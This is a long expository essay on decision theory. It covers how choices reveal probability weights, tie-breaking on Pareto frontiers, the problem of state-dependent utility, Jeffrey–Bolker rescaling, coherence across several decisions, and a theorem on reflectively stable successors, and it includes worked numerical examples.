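Suppose the observer knows Ana's payoffs in her own utilities and offers her a series of choices between a sure payoff and a bet that pays 24 in the rain and nothing in the sun. The threshold is the sure payoff divided by 24. The observer sets the first threshold at 1/2 and each later one at the midpoint of the remaining range. Ana values the bet at 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 each time.

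| Sure payoff | Threshold | Ana takes | Remaining range of p | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/2 | sure payoff | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 5/12 | sure payoff | 1/3 to 5/12 | 1/12 |
| 9 | 3/8 | bet | 3/8 to 5/12 | 1/24 |
| 9.5 | 19/48 | bet | 19/48 to 5/12 | 1/48 |

After k such choices the width is 1/3 divided by 2ᵏ, which is about 0.0003 after ten choices and 0.0000003 after twenty. It never reaches zero. If Ana strictly prefers what she takes in each decision, it beats each rejected option by some margin. With finitely many decisions and options, one of those margins is the smallest, and a small enough change in p would not reverse any of her choices. Someone with a slightly different p would therefore have made all the same choices. After the four choices in the table, for example, Ana's weight could still be 0.41. The observer could rule that out by offering her a sure 9.7. She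 would take it if her weight were 0.4 but refuse it at 0.41, because the bet would then be worth 9.84.

Ties are an exception. If an agent with fixed weights chooses A one day and C the next from the same three loads, p must be exactly 1/3. But an observer can't tell from a single choice that there was a tie.

An observer can also identify Ana's exact weight by offering her an infinite menu. If she has to announce a probability of rain and her penalty is the squared error, she announces 0.4, and that one choice reveals her weight. But announcing 0.41 would raise her expected penalty by only 0.0001, so the inference depends on her caring about very small differences.

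The range needs to be narrower when the stakes are higher. Suppose someone who has seen the four choices in the table must decide for Ana whether to take another bet that pays 24 in the rain, and uses the wrong weight from the remaining range. By Ana's own weights, she loses at most 24 × 1/48 = 0.5 from the mistake. If the bet pays 24,000, she could lose as much as 500 from the same error in the weight.

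### When the weights are known and the policy is not

Now suppose the observer knows that the trader's weight on rain is exactly 1/3. A, C and every mixture of the two score 7, while B scores 4. In the rain, the trader could earn 1 by loading only ice cream, 7 by loading some of each, or any average in between by tossing a suitable coin. All of these choices are optimal by her weights, so the weights give her no reason to prefer one to another. Simon Fraser University's commuter is in the same position if the probability of sun is exactly 0.6, because cycling, transit and any random choice between them all cost 3.2 on average.

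Pareto optimality doesn't break the tie either, since A, C and all their mixtures are Pareto optimal. Che and colleagues prove more generally that if a point inside a face is Pareto optimal, so is every other point of the face.

*Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* examines whether the payoffs an optimiser approaches depend only on the weights, or also on the route it takes. For the trader, they depend only on the weights, except at p = 1/3 and p = 2/3. Someone who starts with weights and looks for a policy can usually ignore these two values out of infinitely many. They matter much more when starting with a policy and looking for weights, because every Pareto-optimal policy except A, B and C needs p to be exactly 1/3 or 2/3.

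Dividing money makes the problem worse. Suppose two people have to share 10 units, and each cares only about their own share. Every division that leaves nothing over is Pareto optimal, and the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If the first person's weight is 0.51, the weighted sum is highest when that person gets everything, and if it is 0.49, the sum is highest when the other person does. At 0.5 all these divisions tie, including the equal one. No choice of weights singles out the equal division, so choosing it requires some other criterion.

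### Reaching every point on the frontier

In the comments on abramdemski's essay, cousin_it also proposes a procedure that deals with ties. The setting is several AIs that want to merge into one and need to be able to reach any point on their Pareto frontier. It has three steps:

1. Give the merged AI a weighted sum of the original utility functions. This reaches all the "pointy" points.
2. Allow a list of such sums, with later ones used only to break ties. An example is to maximise U + V, then maximise U among the options that tie. This reaches some points at the ends of flat parts.
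3. Choose at random which of these lists to give to the merged AI. This reaches the rest of the flat parts.

If we treat the trader's two worlds as two AIs, a weight of 0.1 on the first selects A and a weight of 0.5 selects C. A fair coin toss between those two weights yields (4, 8.5), the midpoint of the edge. Setting p = 1/3 and breaking the tie by maximising the second payoff selects A again.

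Jessica Taylor makes this point in reply, saying she doesn't see why tie-breaking is necessary, because any point on the face of a polyhedron is a mixture of that face's corners. She is right if the agents have finitely many policies to mix. Maximizing a weighted sum can then select any corner of the frontier, and randomizing between corners of the same face gives the frontier's other points.

The procedure can reach every point on the frontier, but it can also reach points below it. For example, a coin toss between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 amounts to a coin toss between A and B, and C dominates that coin toss. To stay on the frontier, the agents should randomise only among policies that tie for the highest score under the same set of positive weights.

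This matters for random serial dictatorship, in which a lottery puts people in order and each in turn picks what they like best from what is left. *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (2020) mentions its use in assigning school places, housing and human organs. Any one order gives a Pareto-optimal result if nobody is indifferent between options. But if two people used this procedure to choose among A, B and C, the winner of the lottery would pick A or B, and each person would expect 5.5, while C would give both of them 7.

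Replying to Taylor, cousin_it explains that the tie-breaking step is for a frontier that changes smoothly from flat to curved. Suppose the achievable payoffs are all the points within a distance of 1 from the line segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The frontier is flat from about (0.71, 1.71) to (1.71, 0.71) and rounded at each end. The curve and the flat stretch have the same slope at (0.71, 1.71), so that point maximises a weighted sum only when the weights are equal. Every other point on the flat stretch then maximises the sum too, so no weighted sum selects (0.71, 1.71) on its own. Randomising doesn't help, because the point is not an average of other achievable points. But if the agents maximise the sum of the two payoffs and break ties in favour of the second, they get this point.

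cousin_it says that tie-breaking gives some of these points but not all, and that this doesn't matter "if things are finite enough". That is more cautious than it needs to be. The theorem by Che and colleagues about successive rounds of weights implies that tie-breaking picks out every Pareto-optimal point that is not a mixture of others, provided that the achievable set is closed and convex and the list can have as many entries as there are agents. If the set is also bounded, randomising then reaches the rest of the frontier.

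With two agents, the utility of whichever agent had no weight in the first round can break ties. Che and colleagues show that this can fail with three. In their example, the Pareto-optimal point (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) is one of several that tie when the first two agents have equal weights and the third has none. If the third agent's utility alone breaks the tie, a different point wins. Second-round weights of 2, 1 and 1 keep the original point among the winners, so the first two agents need weight in the second round too.

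Sometimes a strict order of priority is equivalent to a weighted sum. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* shows that this happens exactly when the weights lie in the normal cone at the point the priorities select. A trader who puts earnings in the rain first, and uses earnings in the sun only to break ties, chooses B, as does anyone with p above 2/3. But the equivalence depends on the menu. If the menu also includes a load that earns 10.1 in the rain and −100 in the sun, the trader with strict priorities switches to it, while someone with p = 0.9 stays with B.

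Che, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* that strict priorities like this trader's satisfy only a weaker version of continuity. Continuity is one of the usual axioms for weighted sums, and it requires a ranking to withstand small changes in the payoffs. The trader prefers (10.1, −100) to (10, 1), but the preference reverses if the rain payoff of the new load drops by 0.2.

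## Why choices do not separate probability from utility

The observer who narrowed down Ana's weights with a series of bets already knew how much utility each payoff gave her. Usually an observer sees only outcomes such as money, and has to infer from the same choices both how likely the agent thinks each world is and how much she values money there. The agent's choices depend only on the product of those two quantities. An agent who thinks a world likely but cares little about money in it can therefore choose exactly like one who thinks it unlikely and cares a lot.

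### Two descriptions of one trader

Suppose the figures in the trader's table are takings in hundreds of dollars. She gives rain and sun a probability of 1/2 each, and $100 is worth one unit of utility to her in any weather. As before, she scores A, B and C at 5.5, 5.5 and 7.

Suppose instead that she gives rain a probability of 2/3 and sun 1/3, but that $100 is worth 3/4 of a unit to her in the rain and 3/2 units in the sun, perhaps because she enjoys spending money only in good weather.

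| Load | Utility in rain | Utility in sun | Score with 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 15 | 5.5 |
| B | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 5.25 | 10.5 | 7 |

The scores are the same as before because 2/3 × 3/4 and 1/3 × 3/2 both equal 1/2. This holds for every possible load and every bet.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, credits the economist Edi Karni with often making the point in general form. Suppose an agent gives world i a probability pᵢ, and an outcome x has utility uᵢ(x) for her in that world. Pick any positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ, and let T = a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ. The new probabilities and utilities are

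qᵢ = aᵢpᵢ / T and vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) / aᵢ.

The product qᵢvᵢ(x) is then pᵢuᵢ(x)/T. Since T is the same for every world and outcome, this divides every policy's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the trader's case, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, so T = 3/2. Multiplying the new utilities by T changes only their unit and gives the factors 3/4 and 3/2.

*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) points out that new evidence doesn't help the observer tell the two descriptions apart either. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain on 80% of the days that turn out wet and 20% of those that turn out sunny. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is 0.8 on the first description and 8/9 on the second. The scores for A, B and C are 2.8, 8.2 and 7 on the first description, and about 2.3, 6.8 and 5.8 on the second, so the trader packs umbrellas on both.

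The two descriptions therefore agree about every choice in every decision problem and differ only in how they represent the trader. Further bets could narrow the range of supporting weights, but they cannot help us choose between the two descriptions.

Baccelli (2021) notes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could give every such agent the same probabilities, equal across all states, and put all the differences between agents into their utilities. Instead of giving rain probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, Ana and Ben could both think rain and sun equally likely. Ana would then value a dollar at 0.8 in the rain and 1.2 in the sun, while Ben would value it at 1.2 in the rain and 0.8 in the sun. With these values, Ana would still refuse the bet that Ben accepts.

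Within any one world, the change preserves the agent's ranking of outcomes and the ratios between differences in utility. If her choices depend on what she gets in a world, she must still give that world a positive probability. If they don't, she may think the world is impossible, or she may not care what she gets there.

### When the difference matters

Either description is enough to predict what the trader will load into her van. The difference matters to someone who wants to use her beliefs, such as another trader who looks at her load to judge whether it will rain.

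The game theorist Aumann (1987) raised the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Savage was the statistician whose theory of subjective probability it threatens. In Baccelli's version of Aumann's case, Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he thinks of her chances by offering him bets. Mr. Smith thinks the chances are even, but any sum of money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. A bet that pays a dollar if she lives is therefore worth 1/2 to him now, and a bet that pays a dollar if she dies is worth 1/4. A decision theorist who assumed that he valued money equally in both cases would report that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival.

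In another variation, money would mean nothing to Mr. Smith if his wife died. He would then pay nothing for a bet on her death, so the decision theorist would report that he was certain she would live. Either report might lead Mrs. Smith to agree to the operation.

Financial prices also reflect both probability and utility. A commenter on *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* (2018), another essay by abramdemski, mentions the risk-neutral measure, a set of artificial probabilities that analysts use to price contracts. Suppose investors think a recession and a boom equally likely, but an extra dollar matters twice as much to them in a recession. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays $1 in a recession will sell for about 67 cents and one that pays $1 in a boom for about 33 cents. Anyone who took these prices for the investors' beliefs would overestimate their pessimism.

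### How Savage, Anscombe and Aumann obtain a unique probability

Savage's theorem of 1954 starts with an agent's preferences among acts, which assign an outcome to every world. Two of his axioms limit how those preferences may vary between worlds. Under the first, an agent who prefers one outcome to another must keep that preference within any event that matters to her choices. Under the second, the size of the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on.

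These axioms do exclude some cases. Suppose Mr. Smith would become cautious if his wife died, so that x dollars would be worth √x to him instead of x. He can bet on her death, which has a probability of 1/2, or on an event in which she lives, which has a probability of 1/10. With a prize of $100, he would bet on the event in which she lives, because its expected utility is 10 and that of the other bet is 5. With a prize of $9, he would bet on her death, because the expected utilities are then 0.9 and 1.5. An observer who sees this reversal can conclude that something is wrong with the method.

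Savage concludes that an agent who meets all his axioms acts on a unique probability distribution and a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point. This uniqueness depends on using the same utility function in every world. If we multiply the probability of each world i by aᵢ and divide the utilities in that world by aᵢ, the utility function remains the same across worlds only if all the aᵢ are equal. They then cancel when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

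Francis Anscombe and Aumann used a different method in 1963. They let the agent compare bets on uncertain events with lotteries whose chances she already knows. Suppose she can have a prize if it rains, or a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with a known chance r whatever the weather. If the prize is worth a to her in the rain and b in the sun, and losing is worth nothing, she is indifferent when

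pa = r(pa + (1 − p)b), or r = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a equals b, then r equals p, so the chance at which she becomes indifferent is her probability of rain. But if p is 1/2 and a is twice b, then r is 2/3. Asking her to announce a probability under the squared-error penalty doesn't avoid this problem, because she will also announce 2/3 if she minds a penalty twice as much in the rain.

### The objection and the replies

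The axioms do not require utility to be the same in every world. They concern only preferences, and both descriptions of the trader fit the same preferences, so if the first description meets the axioms, the second does too. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli quotes Karni's conclusion that the uniqueness of the probabilities depends on a convention that does not affect choice.

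Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this objection in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), using bets in different currencies. Suppose a crown will be worth two dollars in world 1 and one dollar in world 2, and an agent is indifferent between a dollar in world 1 and a dollar in world 2. If we assume that a dollar has the same utility in both worlds, she gives each world a probability of 1/2. But she is also indifferent between one crown in world 1 and two crowns in world 2. If we assume that a crown has the same utility in both worlds, she gives world 1 a probability of 2/3. Her preferences meet the axioms in either currency, and they don't show which currency has constant utility.

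Even if outcomes are fully described, an agent's preferences can't confirm that their values are constant across worlds, because we can still rescale the utilities world by world without changing any choice. Savage's defenders can object that money is the wrong kind of outcome, because Savage meant an outcome to be anything that might happen to the person. "$100 as a widower" and "$100 with a living wife" are then different outcomes, and with a full enough description, it seems reasonable to hold an outcome's value constant. But Savage's theorem lets the agent attach any outcome to any world, including the enjoyment of a living wife's company in the world where she has died.

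A more modest defence is that we should assume constant utility whenever the preferences allow it, because it is the simplest convention. Baccelli finds this unconvincing. Economists often accept a simple assumption because it approximates behaviour, but that reason does not apply here, since the simple and complicated accounts predict the same behaviour. Economists who study insurance also routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health. The convention is easy to accept for a coin toss, because few people would value $10 differently after heads than after tails, but much harder to accept for an election or an operation, where people care about the event itself.

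Karni and Schmeidler show that a convention can be useful without revealing beliefs. They start with the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that a risk-averse investor who can hold a riskless asset with zero return will buy some of a risky asset if and only if its expected return is positive. Suppose a risky asset gains $3 in the rain and loses $4 in the sun. Its expected return is −50 cents under the trader's first set of probabilities and about +67 cents under the second. She refuses the asset whichever set is used to describe her, so Arrow's result fails under the second. Karni and Schmeidler restore it by choosing utility units that make the first extra dollar worth 1 in every world, which gives the trader probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. But they say that these probabilities need not be her beliefs and can change when she becomes richer or poorer.

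### Evidence that could separate the two

Hypothetical questions could help separate probability from utility. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) combines an agent's actual preferences with those she would have if the worlds had stated probabilities. We could ask the trader to imagine that rain and sun each have a probability of 1/2, then ask how much money in the rain would be as good as $100 in the sun. If she answers $100, the first description is correct. If she answers $200, a dollar in the sun is worth twice as much to her as a dollar in the rain. Since her actual bets treat the two alike, she must think rain is twice as likely as sun, as in the second description.

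Karni and Mongin argue in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) that this method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the stated probabilities are arbitrary. They find that a different system does, which Karni and Schmeidler first proposed in a 1980 working paper and generalised in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016). In this system, the agent ranks both ordinary acts and lotteries over pairs of a world and a prize, such as an even chance of "rain and $200" or "sun and nothing". The two rankings must agree within each world. Even when constant utility would fit her choices, the resulting probabilities may differ from Anscombe and Aumann's.

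These methods need answers about situations that no experimenter can create, such as one where the trader faces an even chance of rain. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way.

He later described some exceptions. One, which goes back to work by the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961, involves agents who can influence which world occurs. Suppose a manager makes a good year 50% likely under one bonus scheme and 75% likely under another, at no cost to herself. We want to multiply her probabilities of a good and a bad year by b₁ and b₂, and divide the utilities by the same numbers, while keeping her scores the same. The new probabilities must sum to one under each scheme:

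b₁/2 + b₂/2 = 1 and 3b₁/4 + b₂/4 = 1.

The only solution is b₁ = b₂ = 1, so no other description of this kind fits. With n worlds, Baccelli's proof requires n linearly independent probability vectors, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. It also assumes that the value of money in a given world doesn't depend on the bonus scheme.

The same algebra can apply to people who cannot influence events but who consider several probability distributions and judge each option by whichever is worst for it. Baccelli concludes that, under the same assumptions, their choices can sometimes reveal their beliefs. For someone who maximises expected utility with one fixed probability distribution, there is only one equation, so choices still do not separate probability from utility.

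### The wider freedom in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which an agent ranks events, including her own actions, instead of functions from worlds to outcomes. The value V(E) of an event E is the utility she expects if E is true. The main condition, which Bolker (1998) describes in *The Logic of Decision*, is averaging. If A and B cannot both happen and the agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" between them.

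In *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, abramdemski draws each event as an arrow. Its horizontal length is the probability P(E), and its height is Q(E) = P(E)V(E). The slope of the arrow is the event's value. To combine two events that cannot both happen, we add their arrows. We can then tilt or stretch the axes without changing the order of the slopes, as long as we don't reflect the picture and every possible event keeps a positive probability. Algebraically, the new probabilities and values are

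P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d),

where ad − bc is positive and cV + d is positive for every event.

The essay's example is a traveller who can take a left or a right path. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller is also unsure which path she will take, and initially gives all four combinations the same probability. The essay rotates the axes by 30 degrees, but a simpler change is to multiply each probability by 1 − V/2 and divide each value by the same amount:

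| World and path | P | V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Left World, right path | 1/4 | −1 | 3/8 | −2/3 |
| Right World, right path | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 2/3 |
| Right World, left path | 1/4 | −1/2 | 5/16 | −2/5 |

The ranking of the four rows is the same. The value of going left changes from 1/4 to 2/7, and the value of going right changes from −1/4 to −2/9, so the traveller still goes left. But her apparent beliefs are now very strange. Before the change, the probability of Left World was the same whichever way she went. Now it falls to 2/7 if she goes left and rises to 2/3 if she goes right.

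In Savage's framework, we can rescale only whole worlds. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the rescaling factor depends on the value of what happens, so it can change the relative probabilities of two outcomes within the same world. A commenter on the essay, cousin_it, could not make sense of the link between actions and hidden facts. abramdemski agrees that the link is weird but says that it follows from the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, and thinks that Savage's axioms rule it out only by cheating.

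The probabilities become unique if the values of events have no upper or lower limit. The factor 1 − V/2 would give a negative probability to any event worth more than 2. A factor of 1 − V/100 works for values up to 100, but if values have no upper limit, every factor that falls with V eventually becomes negative. If they have no lower limit, the same happens to every factor that rises with V. That leaves only a constant factor, which rescaling cancels. An agent who also satisfies Savage's axioms cannot meet this condition, because the axioms imply that utility is bounded.

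We could instead treat judgements of likelihood as evidence in their own right. If the traveller says the four combinations are equally likely, we can reject the new probabilities in the table. A commenter on the essay prefers the similar approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who justified probabilities through coherence conditions on beliefs before bringing in utility. The philosopher Joyce (1999) also calls it wrong-headed to explain practical reason by reducing the laws of rational belief to something else.

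The mathematics shows that preferences alone cannot separate belief from desire. It doesn't establish the essay's suggestion that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that probability may be more like a measure of how much an agent cares about each world. A traveller who has studied a map may still have a belief about where the left path goes, whatever she wants to find there.

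### Weights on people

When each entry of a payoff vector is a different person's payoff, the unit of each person's utility is also arbitrary. Suppose again that the trader's table gives the payoffs to two people, so that C is the best option when their payoffs are weighted equally.

Dividing the second person's utilities by 10 gives 1, 0.1 and 0.7 for A, B and C, and doesn't change that person's choices. But with equal weights, A now scores 1, B scores 5.05 and C scores 3.85, so B wins. To get the original ranking back, we have to give the second person ten times as much weight as the first, or 10/11 against 1/11. Equal weights can therefore favour different options depending on the units, and a weight of 10/11 is not necessarily a sign of favouritism.

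This affects abramdemski's suggestion that further considerations could lead a group to egalitarian weights. He constructs each person's utilities from that person's own preferences, which do not determine the units. An argument for equal weights therefore needs a rule to fix the units, and different rules can lead to different choices.

The freedom to rescale utilities can also hide disagreements about probability. If Ana and Ben form a partnership, we can describe both as thinking rain and sun equally likely and attribute their differences to their utilities. A weighted sum of those utilities then gives the partnership an expected utility ranking that respects every preference they share. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) finds that once we can identify their separate beliefs and utilities, two expected utility maximisers can reach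 a Pareto-optimal compromise that also maximises expected utility only under very restrictive conditions, even if their utilities may vary from world to world.

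## What several decisions taken together rule out

So far the trader has mostly faced one menu at a time. When she makes two decisions, each choice can be undominated on its own menu and the combined result can still be dominated.

Suppose she loads only ice cream, which earns (1, 10). Someone then offers her a choice between the earlier bet on rain, which pays (11, 0), and a sure (5, 5). She takes the bet, for a total of (12, 10). If she had loaded some of each and taken the sure payoff, she would have had (7, 7) + (5, 5) = (12, 12), which is just as good in the rain and better in the sun.

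No single p supports both of her choices. A is best only if p is at most 1/3, and the bet is best only if p is at least 5/11. The six possible pairs are:

| Load | Second choice | Total | Values of p that support both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sure 5 | (6, 15) | 0 to 1/3 |
| A | bet | (12, 10) | none |
| B | sure 5 | (15, 6) | none |
| B | bet | (21, 1) | 2/3 to 1 |
| C | sure 5 | (12, 12) | 1/3 to 5/11 |
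| C | bet | (18, 7) | 5/11 to 2/3 |

The two pairs that fit no p are also the two dominated pairs, since (18, 7) dominates (15, 6). This follows from the hyperplane argument, applied to totals. If a total is Pareto optimal, some set of weights gives it the highest score. The trader could have changed either choice and kept the other, so each choice must also score highest under those weights. So if no single set of weights supports both choices, another pair or a mixture of pairs dominates the total.

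More decisions make the condition more demanding. Suppose ten sellers each offer her a ticket that pays 1 in the rain, at ten different prices. She can accept or refuse in 1,024 ways, but only 11 fit some p, because she has to buy every ticket priced below p and refuse the rest. If she buys one ticket at 0.6 and refuses another at 0.4, swapping those two decisions would have left her with 0.2 more whatever the weather. An observer who knows that she avoids dominated totals can rule out 1,013 patterns, but cannot tell which of the other 11 to expect.

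Risk aversion doesn't justify choosing both A and the bet. Even if the figures are money rather than utility, and she took the bet as insurance against a wet day, (12, 12) is the better insurance. New information could justify the pair. Suppose she starts with a p of 0.3, loads ice cream, and then hears rain predicted by the forecaster who predicts it on 80% of wet days and 20% of sunny ones. Her p rises to about 0.63, and the bet is now the better choice. We then have to judge a policy that includes a response to each forecast, not just the two choices she made.

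### Prices in place of probabilities

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates the same point with a price per life instead of a probability. Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one five-year-old, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three lives. Suppose he pays for the transplant and turns down ten of the machines. The transplant makes sense only if he would pay at least $1,000,000 to save a life, and refusing the machines makes sense only if he would pay at most about $33,000. No price per life fits both decisions, and spending the million dollars on the machines instead would save 29 more lives. Either decision could be right on its own. For example, a hospital with nothing better to buy should pay for the transplant.

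Robert doesn't have to value every life equally. He may think a child's life is worth several old people's, as long as he keeps to a consistent rate. Yudkowsky uses fruit to show why the rate must be consistent. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, the second only if it is worth at most 2, and the third only if it is worth at most 3. If she had kept to any fixed rate, she would have refused at least one of these trades and would not have lost 3 apples for nothing.

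Probabilities that don't add up to one cause the same kind of loss. In Yudkowsky's example, someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. If they bet on those figures, they would pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads and 0.7 for one that pays 1 on tails. Together the tickets cost 1.3 and pay 1 however the coin lands. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

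The price argument is only approximate when options are large. Suppose Robert has $4,000,000 left and can't afford a $5,000,000 programme that would save 15 lives, so he spends the money on one that saves 8. He has passed up saving lives at about $333,000 each and paid $500,000 each to save others. No single price per life is consistent with both decisions, but he could not have saved more lives with the money he had. The argument would hold if he could buy four-fifths of the larger programme and save 12 lives.

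### When only one of the decisions arises

The argument from totals applies only if the agent receives both payoffs. The cautious trader from earlier takes C at her usual market and (4, 4) over (3, 30) at another, and no single set of weights supports both choices. If she visits only one market, she never adds the payoffs together, so the mismatch doesn't leave her worse off.

This changes if she has a prior over the problems and compares whole plans before she knows which problem she will face. If the two markets are equally likely, her cautious plan earns (5.5, 5.5) on average. Tossing a coin between B and C at the usual market and taking (3, 30) at the other earns her (5.75, 17) on average.

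The problems don't have to be equally likely. Suppose the trader who chooses A and the bet has a 90% chance of facing only the choice of load and a 10% chance of facing only the choice about the bet. Her plan averages (2, 9). If she takes the sure 5 and switches from A to C with probability 0.15, the average is about (2.21, 9.10). Two choices with no common weights can be improved on as long as each problem has some chance of arising and the weather doesn't affect which one does. The chances of the problems affect only which plan is an improvement.

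### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (April 2026) presents a theorem that derives common weights without assuming that the agent prefers larger payoffs or avoids losses. The agent chooses between lotteries with known chances over a finite list of outcomes. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action, and every scenario has the same number of actions. The agent responds to a scenario by choosing an action, possibly at random.

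The essay's first axiom, which it calls consequentialism, requires the agent's response to depend only on the list of lotteries. Many strange agents meet this condition, including one that always takes the first action and one that gives each outcome a number and picks the lottery whose expected value is closest to 12.

The second axiom, reflective stability, concerns the head of an organisation who is about to retire. She picks a successor, who will face a scenario drawn at random, and her choice doesn't affect the chance of each scenario being drawn. A valid successor would, in every scenario, give each outcome the same chance as she would. Whenever a valid successor is available, her choice must give the same overall lottery over outcomes as picking a valid one. Each candidate amounts to a lottery over outcomes, so choosing a successor is itself a scenario, and the first axiom applies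 to it.

The agent that aims for 12 fails this test. Suppose one scenario offers expected values of 10 and 20, another offers 13 and 14, and the two are equally likely. The agent would take 10 and 13, so a successor just like it would average 11.5. A successor that takes 10 and 14 would average 12. The agent therefore hands over to a successor that behaves differently from itself.

The key step of the proof is a lemma about opposite changes. Suppose the leader's choice leads to lottery L₁ in scenario 1 and to L₂ in scenario 2. Let d be some change in the chances, such as ten percentage points more for one outcome and ten fewer for another. The lemma states that if L₁ + d was available in scenario 1, then L₂ − d can't have been available in scenario 2. To prove it, suppose both were available and compare two successions, each with two equally likely scenarios:

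| | Candidate listed first | Candidate listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Succession X: scenarios 1 and 2 | L₁ and L₂ (valid) | L₁ and L₂ − d |
| Succession Y: scenario 1, and one where every action gives L₂ − d | L₁ + d and L₂ − d | L₁ and L₂ − d (valid) |
| Overall lottery in both successions | (L₁ + L₂)/2 | (L₁ + L₂ − d)/2 |

The leader sees the same two lotteries in the same order in successions X and Y. Reflective stability requires the leader to choose the left lottery in X and the right one in Y. Consequentialism requires the same choice in both successions, so the leader cannot satisfy both axioms.

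The trader who chose A and then the bet breaks the same condition if we treat her payoff vectors as we have just treated lotteries. She could have moved from A by (6, −5) to (7, 5), which is a mixture of her three loads, and she could have made the opposite move, (−6, 5), from the bet to the sure payoff. We can find this conflict without assuming that she wants larger payoffs. A trader who always picked the worst option under some fixed weights would avoid it, because she would be maximising the negative of the weighted sum.

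The lemma also applies to a scenario paired with itself. An agent that randomises between two different lotteries could move towards either one, and those moves are in opposite directions, so a reflectively stable agent never randomises in this way.

The rest of the proof resembles the hyperplane argument. The essay shows that all the changes the leader could have made but did not, across every scenario, form a convex set. By the lemma, this set shares no point with its mirror image, so a hyperplane separates the two. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane assigns a utility to each outcome, and the leader always chooses a lottery with the highest expected utility. Only one direction works, because for any two directions we can construct a scenario in which they require different choices.

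Several lotteries may tie along that direction. The essay then repeats the argument within the hyperplane of tied lotteries, which gives a further direction at right angles to the first, and continues until only one lottery is left. With n outcomes this takes at most n − 1 directions. For example, with three outcomes the lotteries fill a triangle, and all the lotteries along one edge may tie. The agent then has to choose the corner at the same end of that edge every time, so its choices can't be arbitrary even among lotteries that tie along the first direction.

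Che and colleagues' rounds of weights use the same device, which makes the essay's idea of an expected utility maximiser broader than usual. An agent that cares first about its chance of survival and uses money only to break ties would qualify, although its preferences violate continuity. The converse also holds. A valid successor does best in each scenario by the leader's ordered list of utilities, so it also does best on average.

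The theorem does not determine the utilities. If the outcomes are an apple, some bread and some chocolate, the first direction can point anywhere around a circle. An agent that always seeks chocolate and one that always avoids it can both be reflectively stable.

The case for the second axiom is that an organisation whose leaders choose successors unlike themselves will not keep behaving as it does now. That may be a reason to expect stable agents to last longer, but it doesn't show that an unstable agent is making a mistake. The essay accepts that people seldom choose their own successors. It suggests that adopting a plan is like choosing the agent one will be when the next news arrives, but lists several ways the comparison fails. For instance, thinking can improve a person's predictions, whereas in the theorem the probabilities of the scenarios are fixed.

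The first axiom also rules out any agent whose choice depends on the options it has already turned down. Some philosophers think such agents can avoid dominated choices without maximising expected utility.

### An agent that accepts a range of probabilities

Suppose the trader can't settle on a probability of rain and regards every p from 0.4 to 0.6 as acceptable. She prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every such p. The bet (11, 0) has an expected value between 4.4 and 6.6, depending on p, so she prefers neither the bet to a sure 5 nor a sure 5 to the bet.

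She isn't indifferent between them either. If she were, raising the sure payoff to 5.1 would make her prefer it, but 5.1 is still between 4.4 and 6.6. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) calls this a preferential gap in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). His example is someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't choose when a dollar is added to the egg. An agent with a preferential gap violates completeness, the axiom that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

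An agent like this has many weights at once. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau dropped completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and showed that the agent is then represented by a convex set of expected utilities rather than a single one. The utilities in that set may vary from world to world, and Nau needs a stronger axiom to ensure that every member pairs a probability with a utility function that is the same in all worlds.

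Gaps seem to leave the trader open to loss. She starts with the sure (5, 5). Someone offers her the bet in exchange, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer (5, 5) to the bet. Someone then offers her (4.9, 4.9) for the bet, and she accepts for the same reason. This leaves her worse off in both worlds than when she started. Thornley traces this kind of money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off, to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

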